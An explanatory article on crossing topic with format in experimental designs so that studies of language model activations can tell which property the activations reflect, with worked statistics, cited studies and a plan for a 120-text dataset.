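# Crossing topic with format to separate what language model activations represent

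## Why topic and format must be varied separately

A language model turns each text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers compare these lists to learn which texts a model handles in similar ways. The comparisons are hard to interpret because texts on the same topic usually share a format too. Recipes tend to come in numbered steps, and tax advice often comes in a letter from an accountant. If a model's activations for fifty recipes resemble one another, the cause could be the cooking or the numbered steps, and the fifty recipes alone can't show which. Researchers can separate the two with a crossed design, a method from experimental statistics. They write every topic in every format and measure how much the activations vary with each.

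### From a text to a point in space

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A model then assigns each token a vector, which in current models is a list of thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. A multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token position separately, then transforms the result. An activation is the vector at a given token and layer.

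Layers add to the vector; they do not replace it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the running vector after layer $\ell$, which the field calls the residual stream, as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector before any layer has acted, and the other terms are the outputs of attention and of the perceptron at each layer so far. The state at layer 20 is therefore the starting vector plus forty additions. (The formula leaves out the rescaling that real models apply along the way.)

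Comparing texts usually requires one vector per text, but a model produces activations for every token. Many studies use the last token's activation. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole text. Other studies average over all the tokens. The choice can matter particularly for format. A letter ends in a signature and a recipe may end in "serve hot", so the last token's activation may carry a good deal of information about how texts of that kind end. Either method gives each text one vector per layer, with thousands of dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it gives 32 vectors per text.

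A clustering algorithm looks for clusters, which are groups of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. It does this without using any labels for the texts, and the researcher checks afterwards which labels the clusters match. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, applied this method to 10,000 sentences from five sources: film subtitles, documents of the European Medicines Agency, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence, grouped the sentences into five clusters, and labeled each cluster with its most common source. With BERT, an early model from Google, the label matched the actual source for about 88% of the sentences.

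Each source had its own subject and its own way of writing, so the clusters could have followed either or both. The misplaced sentences give evidence for each. A subtitle mentioning a virus went to the medical cluster, presumably because of its subject. "What is Avonex?", a question from the medical documents about a drug, went to the subtitle cluster, where questions are common. Of the 597 misplaced sentences in the software cluster, 340 contained numbers.

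### What counts as topic and what counts as format

Topic is what a text is about, and format is how its writer arranges and words it. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages by both, with 24 topics defined by subject matter and 24 formats defined by style, intent and venue.

Format is a looser term than topic, and it covers several things that an experimenter could vary separately. Layout is the visible arrangement of a text, such as numbered lines, headings, or a greeting at the top. Register is the variety of language that suits a situation. Biber and Conrad (2012), in *Describing the situational characteristics of registers and genres*, tie it both to a situation of use and to linguistic features found throughout the text. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, they give "ok, see ya later" as an ordinary way to end a conversation that would be almost inconceivable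 at the end of a textbook. Computer scientists often write "genre" where linguists write "register", as Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) note in *Register Always Matters*.

A template is a fixed frame of words and punctuation with slots for the content, such as "Where is ... located?". *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a more abstract kind, the syntactic template, which is a frequent sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" have the same syntactic template.

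Topic and format are easy to confuse. Wettig and colleagues, for example, list recipes under both the topic Food & Dining and the format Tutorial. The word "recipe" names both a subject and a form, so an experiment has to separate the two, with cooking as the topic and numbered steps as the format. Some linguists even count subject matter among the things that determine register.

A mathematical proof is harder to classify. It resembles a format because it has a conventional layout and wording, and one can prove things about primes, triangles or tax schedules. It also has an order of inference, and it is not obvious whether that belongs to topic or format. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, treat it as content. Their 18 reasoning concepts include modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", conclude "B"), and their formats are six ways of writing such a concept down, including French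 prose, Python code and mathematical notation. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, contrast topic with the approach a model takes to solving a problem, which is closely related to inference. Both choices are defensible. Whether a proof counts as a topic or a format depends on what the experimenter holds fixed, so a study concerned with the order of inference itself would do better to vary it as a separate property.

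People disagree about these labels even when they have guidelines. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of about 9,100 sentences for topic and for genre, which they define by communicative purpose. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, genre scored 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for five-sentence passages. Ten broad topics scored 0.52 for both. This disagreement is a problem for anyone labelling existing text, but less of one for an experimenter who has texts written for the study and can choose clear cases.

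### Two readings of one cluster

Suppose a researcher collects a hundred recipes in numbered steps and a hundred pieces of tax advice in letters, runs them through a model, and finds two tight clusters at some middle layer. The clusters might reflect subject, with food in one and tax in the other. They might instead reflect structure, with step-by-step instructions in one and correspondence in the other, in which case the same split would have appeared if the steps had explained how to change a tyre. Structure might mean surface marks, such as a digit at the start of each line, or it might mean that the text walks through actions in order, whatever marks it carries.

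Both readings fit the two clusters perfectly. Adding ten thousand more recipes and letters would not show which is correct, because each new text would pair topic and format in the same way. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from its activations. A probe would not settle the question either, because it could separate the two groups without error by relying on topic, format or a mix of both.

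Published results partly support each reading. When Wettig and colleagues grouped web pages by their embeddings (vectors that a smaller language model computes for whole documents), the groups matched topic far better than format, with scores of 0.46 and 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. By contrast, Yuan and Su found that texts grouped by form, such as Python or French, in the raw activations of five language models.

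The mathematics study by Goudarzi and colleagues suggests that activations reflect procedure more than topic. Eight models solved 3,800 problems each, and the researchers clustered a summary of the models' internal activity during each solution. Only 36.9% of the clusters drew more than 70% of their members from one mathematical topic, compared with 81.8% when the researchers clustered the words of the same solutions. They also asked models to solve the same problem by different methods. For 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model, those solutions landed in different clusters, while rewording a problem mostly left its cluster unchanged in seven of the eight models. However, the summary records the size of the activations in each component of the model and a measure of how strongly that component affects the model's predictions, but discards the direction of the activation vectors,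 which could well differ by topic.

### Crossing the two

The imaginary collection has no tax advice in numbered steps and no recipes in letters. Adding both gives a two-by-two table of topic and format.

| | Numbered steps | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooking** | "1. Melt the butter. 2. Stir in the flour." | "Dear Anna, melt the butter first, then stir in the flour." |
| **Tax** | "1. Add up your income. 2. Subtract your allowances." | "Dear Anna, add up your income first, then subtract your allowances." |

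If the model groups texts by topic, tax advice written as steps will lie near the tax letters; if it groups them by format, the same advice will lie near the recipes written as steps. Recipes written as letters provide a second, separate check. The four kinds of text may also form four clusters, in which case it is useful to measure how far apart the clusters lie in the topic and format directions.

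In statistics, a factor is a property that the experimenter varies, and its levels are the values it takes. Here the factors are topic, with the levels cooking and tax, and format, with the levels numbered steps and letter. A cell is one combination of levels, such as a letter about cooking, and can contain any number of texts. A design is crossed when every level of one factor occurs with every level of the other.

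The main effect of topic is the average activation of the two tax cells minus the average activation of the two cooking cells. The main effect of format is the corresponding difference between steps and letters, averaged over both topics. The interaction is the part of a cell's activation that the sum of the two main effects doesn't account for. It is zero if switching from cooking to tax moves the activations by the same distance in the same direction in both formats. It may well not be zero, because a recipe in a letter reads like family correspondence and tax advice in a letter reads like business, so the letter format might affect each topic differently.

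The original two cells, tax letters and recipes in steps, provide only one difference. It combines the effects of topic, format and any interaction between them, and no analysis can separate them. Four cells provide three independent differences, which is just enough to estimate two main effects and an interaction.

Adding formats does not separate topic from format if the topics share none of them. Suppose the researcher adds recipes on index cards and tax advice in office memos. The researcher can then compare steps with cards within cooking, and letters with memos within tax. But in this nested design, every comparison between cooking and tax is still a comparison between different formats, however large the set grows.

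Training data can also entangle topic with format, and models can learn the entanglement. Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on simple facts and gave each kind of fact its own sentence frame. In a country fact, for instance, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. They then swapped the frames, for example by putting country facts into the frame used for genre facts in training. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the smallest model and from 0.94 to 0.40 in the largest. It stayed at 0.90 or higher when they kept the familiar frame but replaced key words with their antonyms. These models had learned to rely partly on the frame to choose which fact to produce. The experiment measured answers, not activations, but it makes it hard to dismiss in advance the possibility that activations represent sentence structure rather than topic.

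Research on whether models internally distinguish a test from ordinary use provides a real two-by-two table of activations. Earlier studies had trained probes that were very good at telling benchmark questions from chat messages. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, pointed out that benchmark questions also have a rigid format, so purpose and format varied together. She filled in the two missing cells with users' messages rewritten as benchmark-style questions and casual dialogue openings from a test dataset. A probe trained in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 98.8% of the ordinary benchmark questions "evaluation" and none of the chat messages. But it also labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user messages "evaluation" and none of the casual test items, so it had learned the format rather than the purpose.

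Rewriting users' messages in an academic register without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe, so layout and template were responsible, not register. This is a good reason to keep the parts of format distinct. Training a new probe on all four cells reduced the error on the rewritten messages to 7.2%, and the new probe recognised every casual test item. But both user cells came from one collection of chats and both test cells came from other datasets, so the new probe may partly be detecting where a text came from. A confound is a second property that varies along with the one under study, and crossing two factors removes only the confound between those two.

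The researcher first measures how strongly topic and format are associated in ordinary text. The association is weak across the web as a whole but strong for some pairs. The researcher then writes texts for every combination of topic and format and records the model's activations at each layer. Next, the researcher calculates how much of the variation in activations is due to topic, format and their interaction, and compares the distances between texts with the distances each interpretation predicts. Finally, the researcher checks whether a probe trained on one format works on another, and alters activations directly to find out whether the model's output depends on them.

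## How topic and format go together in ordinary text

Wettig and colleagues measured how topic and format go together in 200 billion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They labeled every page by topic and by format, and the reliability of the result depends partly on how they made those labels.

The researchers drafted broad categories, starting from existing schemes such as a crowd-sourced web directory and Google's advertising categories. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model, then sorted sample pages, and they revised the categories after reading its choices. For instance, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models chose between the two with low confidence. The final topics include Politics, Health and Hardware, and the formats include News Article, Tutorial and Legal Notices.

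The researchers instructed the large model to label topic and format separately. For example, a book excerpt about a first date belongs under Social Life, not Literature, and a research paper on a legal question is not a Legal Notice. Running the large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate it. The classifier agreed with the large model on 93.5% of pages for topic and 91.8% for format. These figures leave out the hardest cases because they cover only pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident (86% of pages for topic and 79% for format).

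### Measuring the association

For a single pair, such as Health and FAQ, Wettig and colleagues used normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(t,f) = \log\frac{p(t,f)}{p(t)\,p(f)} \Big/ \log\frac{1}{p(t,f)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of pages with topic $t$, $p(f)$ the share with format $f$, and $p(t,f)$ the share with both. If topic and format are independent, $p(t,f)$ equals $p(t)\,p(f)$ and the score is 0. A score of 1 means the two occur only together, and a negative score means they occur together less often than they would by chance. Most of the 576 pairs scored close to 0. Software Development with Documentation was one of the exceptions, partly because the guidelines list source code and README files as examples of Documentation.

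For the corpus as a whole they used normalised mutual information, or NMI:

$$\text{NMI}(T;F) = \frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)}, \qquad I(T;F)=\sum_{t,f} p(t,f)\log\frac{p(t,f)}{p(t)\,p(f)}$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain one is about a page's label before seeing the page. The mutual information $I$ measures how much learning one label reduces uncertainty about the other. NMI is 0 when the labels are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

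The result was about 0.10. With the topic shares that Wettig and colleagues publish, guessing a page's topic is as uncertain as guessing among 21 equally common topics. Knowing the page's format reduces that number to about 16. They conclude that treating topic and format as independent is a good approximation, and it was good enough for their purpose, which was to choose the proportions of topics and formats in training data separately.

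Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a labelled collection of 23.6 billion web documents, reports a similar figure, an average NMI of 0.079 between its categories on 2,017 random pages. But that average also includes pairs such as subject and text-extraction errors, so it is not really a second measurement of topic against format.

NMI can be low even when a particular topic and format are almost completely confounded, because it weights each pair by how common it is. Documentation makes up 0.6% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, and Software Development about 2%. Even if every Documentation page were about software development, that format would add less than 0.01 to the NMI. A researcher who crossed software and cooking with documentation and tutorials could not detect this confound from the overall NMI. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) reports that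 NMI also tends to understate dependence between variables with many categories in large datasets, which may well apply to 24 topics and 24 formats across a web corpus.

### How a weak association distorts a comparison

An association of 0.10 does more damage than one might expect, even when it is evenly spread. Suppose a model represents each text with only two numbers. Cooking contributes (1, 0) and tax (−1, 0), while numbered steps contribute (0, 2) and letters (0, −2), so a recipe written as numbered steps lies at (1, 2). With format held fixed, the two topics differ by (2, 0), which has a squared length of 4.

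Now suppose the collection contains equal numbers of cooking and tax texts, with 90% of the cooking texts written as steps and 90% of the tax texts written as letters. The average cooking text lies at (1, 1.6) and the average tax text at (−1, −1.6). The difference is (2, 3.2), with a squared length of 4 + 10.24 = 14.24. Format contributes 10.24 of this, or about 72% of what appears to be a difference in topic.

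That corpus has an NMI of 0.53, which would worry most people. But a split of 68.4% to 31.6% gives an NMI of 0.10, the same as the web's, and the apparent squared topic difference is still 6.17, about 50% larger than the true one.

| Split between formats | NMI | Apparent squared topic difference | Apparent squared format difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 68.4 / 31.6 | 0.10 | 6.17 | 16.54 |
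| 90 / 10 | 0.53 | 14.24 | 18.56 |

Let $s$ be the gap between the two shares, 0.8 for the 90/10 split and 0.368 for the milder one. The apparent squared topic difference is $4 + 16s^2$. In a balanced two-by-two table, $s$ is also the ordinary correlation between topic and format, so an NMI of 0.10 here corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, which few researchers would ignore.

The skew inflates the smaller effect proportionally more. At an NMI of 0.10, the format difference grows by 3% and the topic difference by 54%. In this example, format actually accounts for four times as much squared difference as topic, but the skewed samples give ratios of 2.7 and 1.3. Averaging within each of the four cells and then across them would recover the true value, provided that every cell contains some texts.

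### What clusters of embeddings follow

The cluster scores of 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format are also NMI values. Wettig and colleagues formed the clusters with k-means, which assigns each page to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. They used 24 clusters, and using 576 instead changed the scores by no more than 0.03.

Some of the 0.13 probably comes from topic, which predicts format a little. Clusters that followed only the 24 topic labels could still score up to about 0.10 against format. The small remainder could come from format itself or from finer distinctions of subject. Either way, these clusters reflect format very little. We can't infer the same about the activations of a language model that writes text, because developers train embedding models to place texts of related meaning close together.

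*GEM* (Min, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) objects to both sides of such a comparison. It argues that hand-made categories reflect human distinctions, which may not match the ones models learn, and that k-means suits embeddings badly because they crowd into a narrow cone and a few large clusters can absorb the rest. The second problem does not seem to have arisen here, since the 24 clusters were more even in size than the topics and formats. The first is harder to answer and applies to any study that starts from labels.

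### Genre classifiers that meet a new topic

Researchers who built genre classifiers found the same entanglement of topic and format well before large language models. A classifier for FAQ pages can learn to rely on words such as "hurricane" if many of its training FAQs are about hurricanes. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, measured how much this reliance hurts performance.

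The researchers collected about 1.7 million texts in six genres, each from its own source, such as reviews from Amazon, instructions from Stack Exchange, and encyclopedic articles from Wikipedia. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, scored every text on 25 topics. For each topic, the researchers built two training sets of equal size, one from the texts in each genre that scored highest on the topic and one from those that scored lowest. They trained a classifier on each set and tested both on new texts about the topic.

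With 1,000 training texts per genre, RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, had an F1 score of 94.9 after on-topic training and 78.8 after off-topic training. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is lowered by both missed texts and false alarms. With 30 texts per genre, the scores were 77.0 and 52.1. The gaps for BERT-large were about the same size.

The on-topic training set resembles one row of a crossed table. Its texts share a topic across genres, so topic words do little to distinguish the genres. In the off-topic set, each genre keeps the usual topics of its source. This difference probably explains much of the gap, but on-topic training also exposes the classifier to the test vocabulary, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. Training on several other topics, each balanced across genres, and testing on a new one could separate them.

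Roussinov and Sharoff also generated artificial texts on the missing topic in every genre and added them to the off-topic training set. This raised average scores by 2 to 6 points, but it helped little when a topic occurred mostly in one genre, as law did in news.

They also gave ChatGPT five examples of each of two genres and asked it to classify a new text. It was right 83% of the time with on-topic examples and 42% with off-topic ones, which is no better than guessing. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024) repeated the test more systematically on six models of that period. Off-topic examples lowered the accuracy of all six, from 90.4% to 68.8% for GPT-4o and from 84.4% to 75.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

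The researchers then wrote a prompt that listed stylistic features to use and forbade any criterion based on topic. GPT-4o rose to 76.0%, recovering a third of its loss, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 82.0%, recovering nearly three quarters. The models could use stylistic cues, so at least part of their failure with the plain prompt came from relying too much on whatever separated the examples, not from lacking information about genre. Devbunova's 2026 probe for test questions failed in a similar way, but the misleading cue was format instead of topic, because the probe had learned the layout of benchmarks.

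### Probes that meet a new topic

In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) looked for the same gap in models' internal vectors. They used 25,492 arguments about eight disputed subjects, including gun control and nuclear energy. They trained linear probes to read four properties: a word's part of speech, the grammatical relation between two words, the type of a named entity, and whether an argument was for, against or neutral. They tested probes on arguments about the same subjects as the training arguments (in-topic) and on arguments about subjects absent from training (cross-topic). All the texts were arguments, so topic varied far more than format.

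Averaged over eight mostly small models, F1 scores were lower across topics than within them, by 0.5 points for part of speech, 1.2 for grammatical relations, 4.5 for named entities and 11.0 for stance. Probes for grammar therefore transferred to new topics almost fully, while probes for stance depended heavily on the topics in their training data. Larger models scored higher overall but tended to have wider gaps. With Llama-2 13B, the stance score fell from 66.8 within topics to 44.2 across them.

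Such a drop may partly reflect unfamiliar entities in the test data, so it does not prove that the model itself mixes the property with the topic. In a breakdown for five of the models, about half of the cross-topic test entities were absent from the probe's training data, compared with about a third of the in-topic ones, and the probes did worse on unfamiliar entities in both conditions. Still, a high in-topic score is weak evidence that a probe has found something independent of topic, and many published probes are supported only by such scores.

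### How far people and models agree on the labels

All these measurements depend on labels, and human annotators agree on them only moderately. Barrett and colleagues compared annotators' genre labels with the actual source of each text. The majority vote of three annotators matched the source for 67.7% of single sentences and 81.1% of five-sentence passages. Some errors were unavoidable. For example, all three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it comes from a work of fiction. Even in the longer passages, annotators found it hard to tell academic texts, biographies and textbooks apart.

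Annotators agreed less about the topic of longer passages than about the topic of single sentences. With 100 topics, agreement, where 0 is again chance, fell from 0.42 for sentences to 0.38 for passages. With 1,000 topics, it fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Annotators had often agreed that a single sentence had no topic. A passage usually had one, so they had to choose among many similar labels.

Language models agree with one another more than these annotators did. *Essential-Web v1.0* compared the labels three open models gave to web pages with those from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On randomly chosen pages, agreement was 0.88 to 0.92 for broad subject and 0.80 to 0.89 for the 24 formats of Wettig and colleagues. The rule was lenient, since each model could give two labels and a single match counted as agreement. Models that learned from similar text may also share mistakes, so these figures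 are weak evidence of accuracy.

Random labelling errors put texts in the wrong cells, which lowers NMI and makes topic and format look more independent than they are. Systematic errors can raise NMI by creating a false association, for example if a labeller labels any text that mentions butter a tutorial.

### Auditing a set of texts

Researchers can check the texts they have collected for an experiment with a cross-table, which has a row for each topic, a column for each format and the number of texts in each cell. Here is an invented set of 300 texts.

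| | Numbered steps | Letter | Forum post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooking** | 45 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| **Tax** | 25 | 45 | 30 | 100 |
| **Gardening** | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | 120 | 60 | 120 | 300 |

The first check is for empty cells. This set has no letters about gardening, so it can't be used to study how the letter format affects gardening texts. The second check compares each cell's count with chance. If topic and format were independent, each cell would hold its row total times its column total, divided by 300. That gives 20 letters about tax, but the set has 45, three quarters of all its letters. The NPMI of that cell is 0.43.

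The NMI of the whole table is 0.12, slightly higher than the figure for the web. Reporting that number alone would make the set seem nearly balanced.

Small samples need a further check, because unrelated labels score above 0 by chance. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) gives an extreme case in which every item is in its own group. This grouping contains no useful information, yet it has the highest possible mutual information with the true labels. For $r$ topics, $c$ formats and $n$ texts, the average mutual information of unrelated labels is roughly $(r-1)(c-1)/(2n)$ in natural-log units. This adds less than 0.01 to the NMI in the table above, but would add about 0.06 with ten topics, ten formats and the same 300 texts.

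The remedy is to shuffle the format labels among the texts many times, compute the NMI after each shuffle, and subtract the average of these scores from the original score. *Evaluating accuracy of community detection using the relative normalized mutual information* (2015) uses the same kind of baseline, a random grouping with the same group sizes. A web-scale corpus doesn't need this correction, but an experiment with a few hundred texts may.

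The same table is also useful for source against format and for source against topic. In the corpus Roussinov and Sharoff assembled, genre and source have an NMI of exactly 1, because each genre comes from a single collection. They removed numbers and punctuation and took extracts from random positions to reduce the differences between sources, but comparing genres within this corpus still cannot rule out an effect of source.

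Empty cells matter more than a high NMI. Statistical methods can adjust for a cell that holds only a few texts, although the estimate will be noisier. But if the dataset has no letters about gardening, these methods can't make up for their absence, so the researcher has to write some or leave either gardening or letters out of the comparison.

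## Building a set of texts that crosses topic with format

Researchers who write their own texts can entirely remove the association between topic and format, because they decide which topics appear in which formats. They choose the factors and levels, decide which combinations to write, produce the texts, and check them before recording any activations. The first two steps matter most because they determine which effects the study can estimate.

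### Choosing factors and levels

The researcher first has to specify what must stay the same when the format changes. For instructions, this can be a list of facts: the goal, the steps and the quantities. The boundary between content and format is not always obvious. Wibisono and Wang (2026) point out in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* that research on writing style usually counts a reviewer's sentiment as style, although turning a positive review into a negative one also changes the information the reader gets. Sentiment can be treated as either content or format, but the researcher has to choose before writing the texts, or only some versions will keep the reviewer's verdict.

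Comparing a letter with a set of numbered steps measures the combined effect of the greeting, the digits and the register, which is fine if the study is about letters as people write them. To find out which part matters, the researcher has to make each part a separate factor, such as numbering or a greeting, that is either present or absent.

The number of topics and formats also matters. With only two topics, such as cooking and tax, the effect of topic is a single difference that could reflect anything separating those subjects, such as physical objects versus money. Using six topics makes this kind of confusion less likely. The topics should be about equally broad, and every format should suit every topic. Numbered steps, letters, FAQs and forum posts can all explain how to do something, so using these four formats can also keep the purpose of the texts constant.

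### Choosing which combinations to write

The smallest design is a minimal pair, such as the same letter with and without its greeting. Since nothing else changes, any difference in activations is due to the greeting. But one pair shows the greeting's effect in only one letter, and that effect might differ in a forum post or a letter about tax.

A full factorial, or fully crossed, design includes every combination of the properties' levels, so it can estimate all the main effects and interactions. Each added two-level property doubles the number of versions of every item, so four properties require 16 versions and ten require 1,024.

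A fractional factorial design uses a chosen part of the full set. Suppose the four properties are numbering, greeting, slang and headings, each present or absent. The researcher could keep only the eight versions with an even number of these properties, and then estimate each main effect by comparing the four versions that have the property with the four that lack it. But in these eight versions, numbering and greeting match (both present or both absent) exactly when slang and headings match. The researcher therefore can't distinguish a special effect of combining numbering with a greeting from a special effect of combining slang with headings.

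A Latin square reduces the number of texts needed to vary three factors that have the same number of levels. Suppose there are four topics and four formats, and the key fact can come in any quarter of the text. Writing every combination takes 64 texts, but a Latin square takes only 16, one for each pair of topic and format. Each position occurs once in every topic and once in every format. For example, the cooking texts might place the fact in quarters 1, 2, 3 and 4 across the four formats, the tax texts in quarters 2, 3, 4 and 1, and so on.

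| Design | Texts needed | What it can estimate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | 2 | The effect of one property in one setting | The property's general effect from its interaction with the setting |
| Full factorial, four two-level properties | 16 | All main effects and interactions | Nothing among the four properties |
| Half of that factorial | 8 | Main effects, if three-way interactions are negligible | Two-way interactions, which merge in pairs |
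| Latin square, three four-level factors | 16 of 64 | Main effects, if the factors don't interact | Each main effect from the interaction of the other two factors |

Both of the reduced designs rely on interactions being small, but interactions in activations are sometimes large, and their size can be hard to predict. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, gave three small models texts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and varied the two colours independently. At middle layers, the interaction made up 49%, 65% and 82% of the total squared effect in the three models. When the two factors were grammatical (singular or plural), the interaction stayed below 10% in the same models.

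A study of topic and format needs every combination of the two, because their interaction is one of the things being measured. Reduced designs, which leave out some combinations, are better suited to properties the researcher only wants to balance, such as the position of the key fact.

With very many properties, another option is a covering array, a set of combinations that tests every pair of properties together at least once. *Imperative Interference* (2026) used one to study a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message). The prompt had 22 removable blocks, which allow about 4.2 million combinations. A covering array keeps the number of trials manageable, but it doesn't guarantee that all combinations of a pair occur equally often, so the estimated effects may still overlap.

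### A worked case with 224 prompts

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) used a full factorial design to vary the surface form of questions while keeping their meaning fixed. The set is built from 14 short questions, such as "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?", that cover arithmetic, logic, general facts and linguistics. Each has a one-token answer. Guda varied four things, with two levels each: the wording of the question, the phrasing of the limits on the answer, a cluttered preamble, and the instruction about output format. This gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of each question, or 224 prompts in total.

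Each version differs from four others in exactly one factor, so the 16 versions of a question contain 32 minimal pairs, eight for each factor. The factorial design is efficient because all 16 versions contribute to estimating the main effect of every factor. Together they provide 15 independent differences: four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction.

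Guda compared eight pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, using the few directions in which the prompts differed most after removing the direction of the token the model was about to predict. Rewording had an effect of up to 0.26 before tuning and at most 0.063 afterwards, on a standardised scale where 0 means no effect. Tuning therefore seems to make these directions less sensitive to wording, though rewording could still affect the thousands of directions this measurement leaves out.

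The set is much weaker for comparing subjects, because no subject has more than four questions. Layout also differs, since eleven questions take an answer such as "Yes" or "No" and the other three are multiple choice, with the options listed in the prompt. If a model separates the question about Lisbon's country from the one about 2 + 2, the list of options may be part of the reason.

### A plan for 120 texts

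Suppose a researcher chooses six topics (cooking, tax, gardening, car repair, first aid and home computing) and four formats (numbered steps, letter, FAQ and forum post). Crossing them gives 24 cells. With five separate content items in each cell, the set has 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 texts. The cooking items might be making a white sauce, poaching an egg, kneading dough, boiling rice and sharpening a knife.

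The researcher could write each item in all four formats, which requires 30 pieces of content, or find new content for every text, which requires 120. Sharing items makes the comparison between formats much more precise, because every letter has a counterpart in numbered steps with the same facts. New content makes the comparison between topics more reliable, because 20 items represent each topic instead of five. Shared items are usually the better choice, since matching content across formats is the main reason to write texts rather than collect existing ones. The researcher can add more items if the topic comparison needs them.

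The 120 texts provide 119 independent differences. Five concern topic, three concern format and 15 concern the interaction between the two. The other 96 are between texts in the same cell. They show how much activations vary when topic and format stay the same, which is why the five items in each cell have to be separate.

Five rewordings of the white sauce recipe would also fill a cell, but they would show only how the model represents white sauce in five wordings. A difference from tax might then be due to milk. Suppose that, along some direction in activation space, the variance between cooking items is 9 and the variance between wordings of one item is 1. With $n$ items and $m$ wordings of each, the variance of the cell's average is

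$$\frac{9}{n} + \frac{1}{nm}$$

The variance of the cell's mean is 9/5 + 1/5 = 2 with five items worded once each, and 9 + 1/5 = 9.2 with one item worded five ways. A researcher who treats the five rewordings as independent will see only the small differences between them and estimate the variance at 0.2, which is 46 times too low. Writing four wordings of each of the five items makes the cell four times as large but lowers the variance only from 2 to 1.85.

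Rewordings are still useful if the analysis doesn't count them as independent samples. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of whether models adopt a false answer suggested to them, crossed two properties of a prompt in three wordings for 1,415 cases. It averaged each effect over the three wordings within a case before averaging over cases, so the sample size remained 1,415. Shu wrote eight versions of the text for each pair of names and calculated uncertainty from the number of complete groups, not the number of texts.

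Format needs replicates too, and their wording should vary. If all 30 letters begin "Dear Anna, I hope you are well", the researcher can't separate the effect of the letter format from the effect of that template. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language studies for a similar mistake. They generalised from a particular list of words to all words, as if the choice of words didn't matter.

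*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. Noël wrapped identical task texts in six framings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairings of a test framing with an ordinary-use framing gave a direction, calculated as the difference between the average activations under the two. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. Adding more tasks to a single pair would have measured that pair's direction more precisely but given no information about the other wordings.

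In the 120-text plan, the researcher can write five templates for each format and use each template once per topic. For letters, the first template would hold the first item from every topic, the second template would hold the second item, and so on. This keeps the total at 120 texts, and the letter format no longer depends on a single greeting.

### Where the texts come from

A program can generate texts from a canonical specification, a structured list of the facts each text must contain. For the white sauce, the specification might list the amounts of butter, flour and milk, then the steps in order. The program inserts these facts into a template for each format. This method gives the best guarantee that all versions have the same content. Yuan and Su, for instance, produced their reasoning texts from specifications.

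Texts written from templates can be stiff, and those in the same format will share whole phrases. Their activations may cluster only because they contain the same words. A specification can also favour one format. If it lists steps in order, it is already close to a set of numbered steps, and the letter written from it may be the same list with a greeting added.

Rewriting by a language model gives more varied prose. For *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write pairs of close paraphrases, one sentence with a particular style feature and the other with less of it or none. GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs for each of 40 features, including contractions, formal tone and sarcasm. Language models tend to produce repetitive examples, so the researchers randomly varied the topic, length, tense, point of view and sentence type they requested. They then used the pairs to train an embedding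 model meant to reflect style and ignore content.

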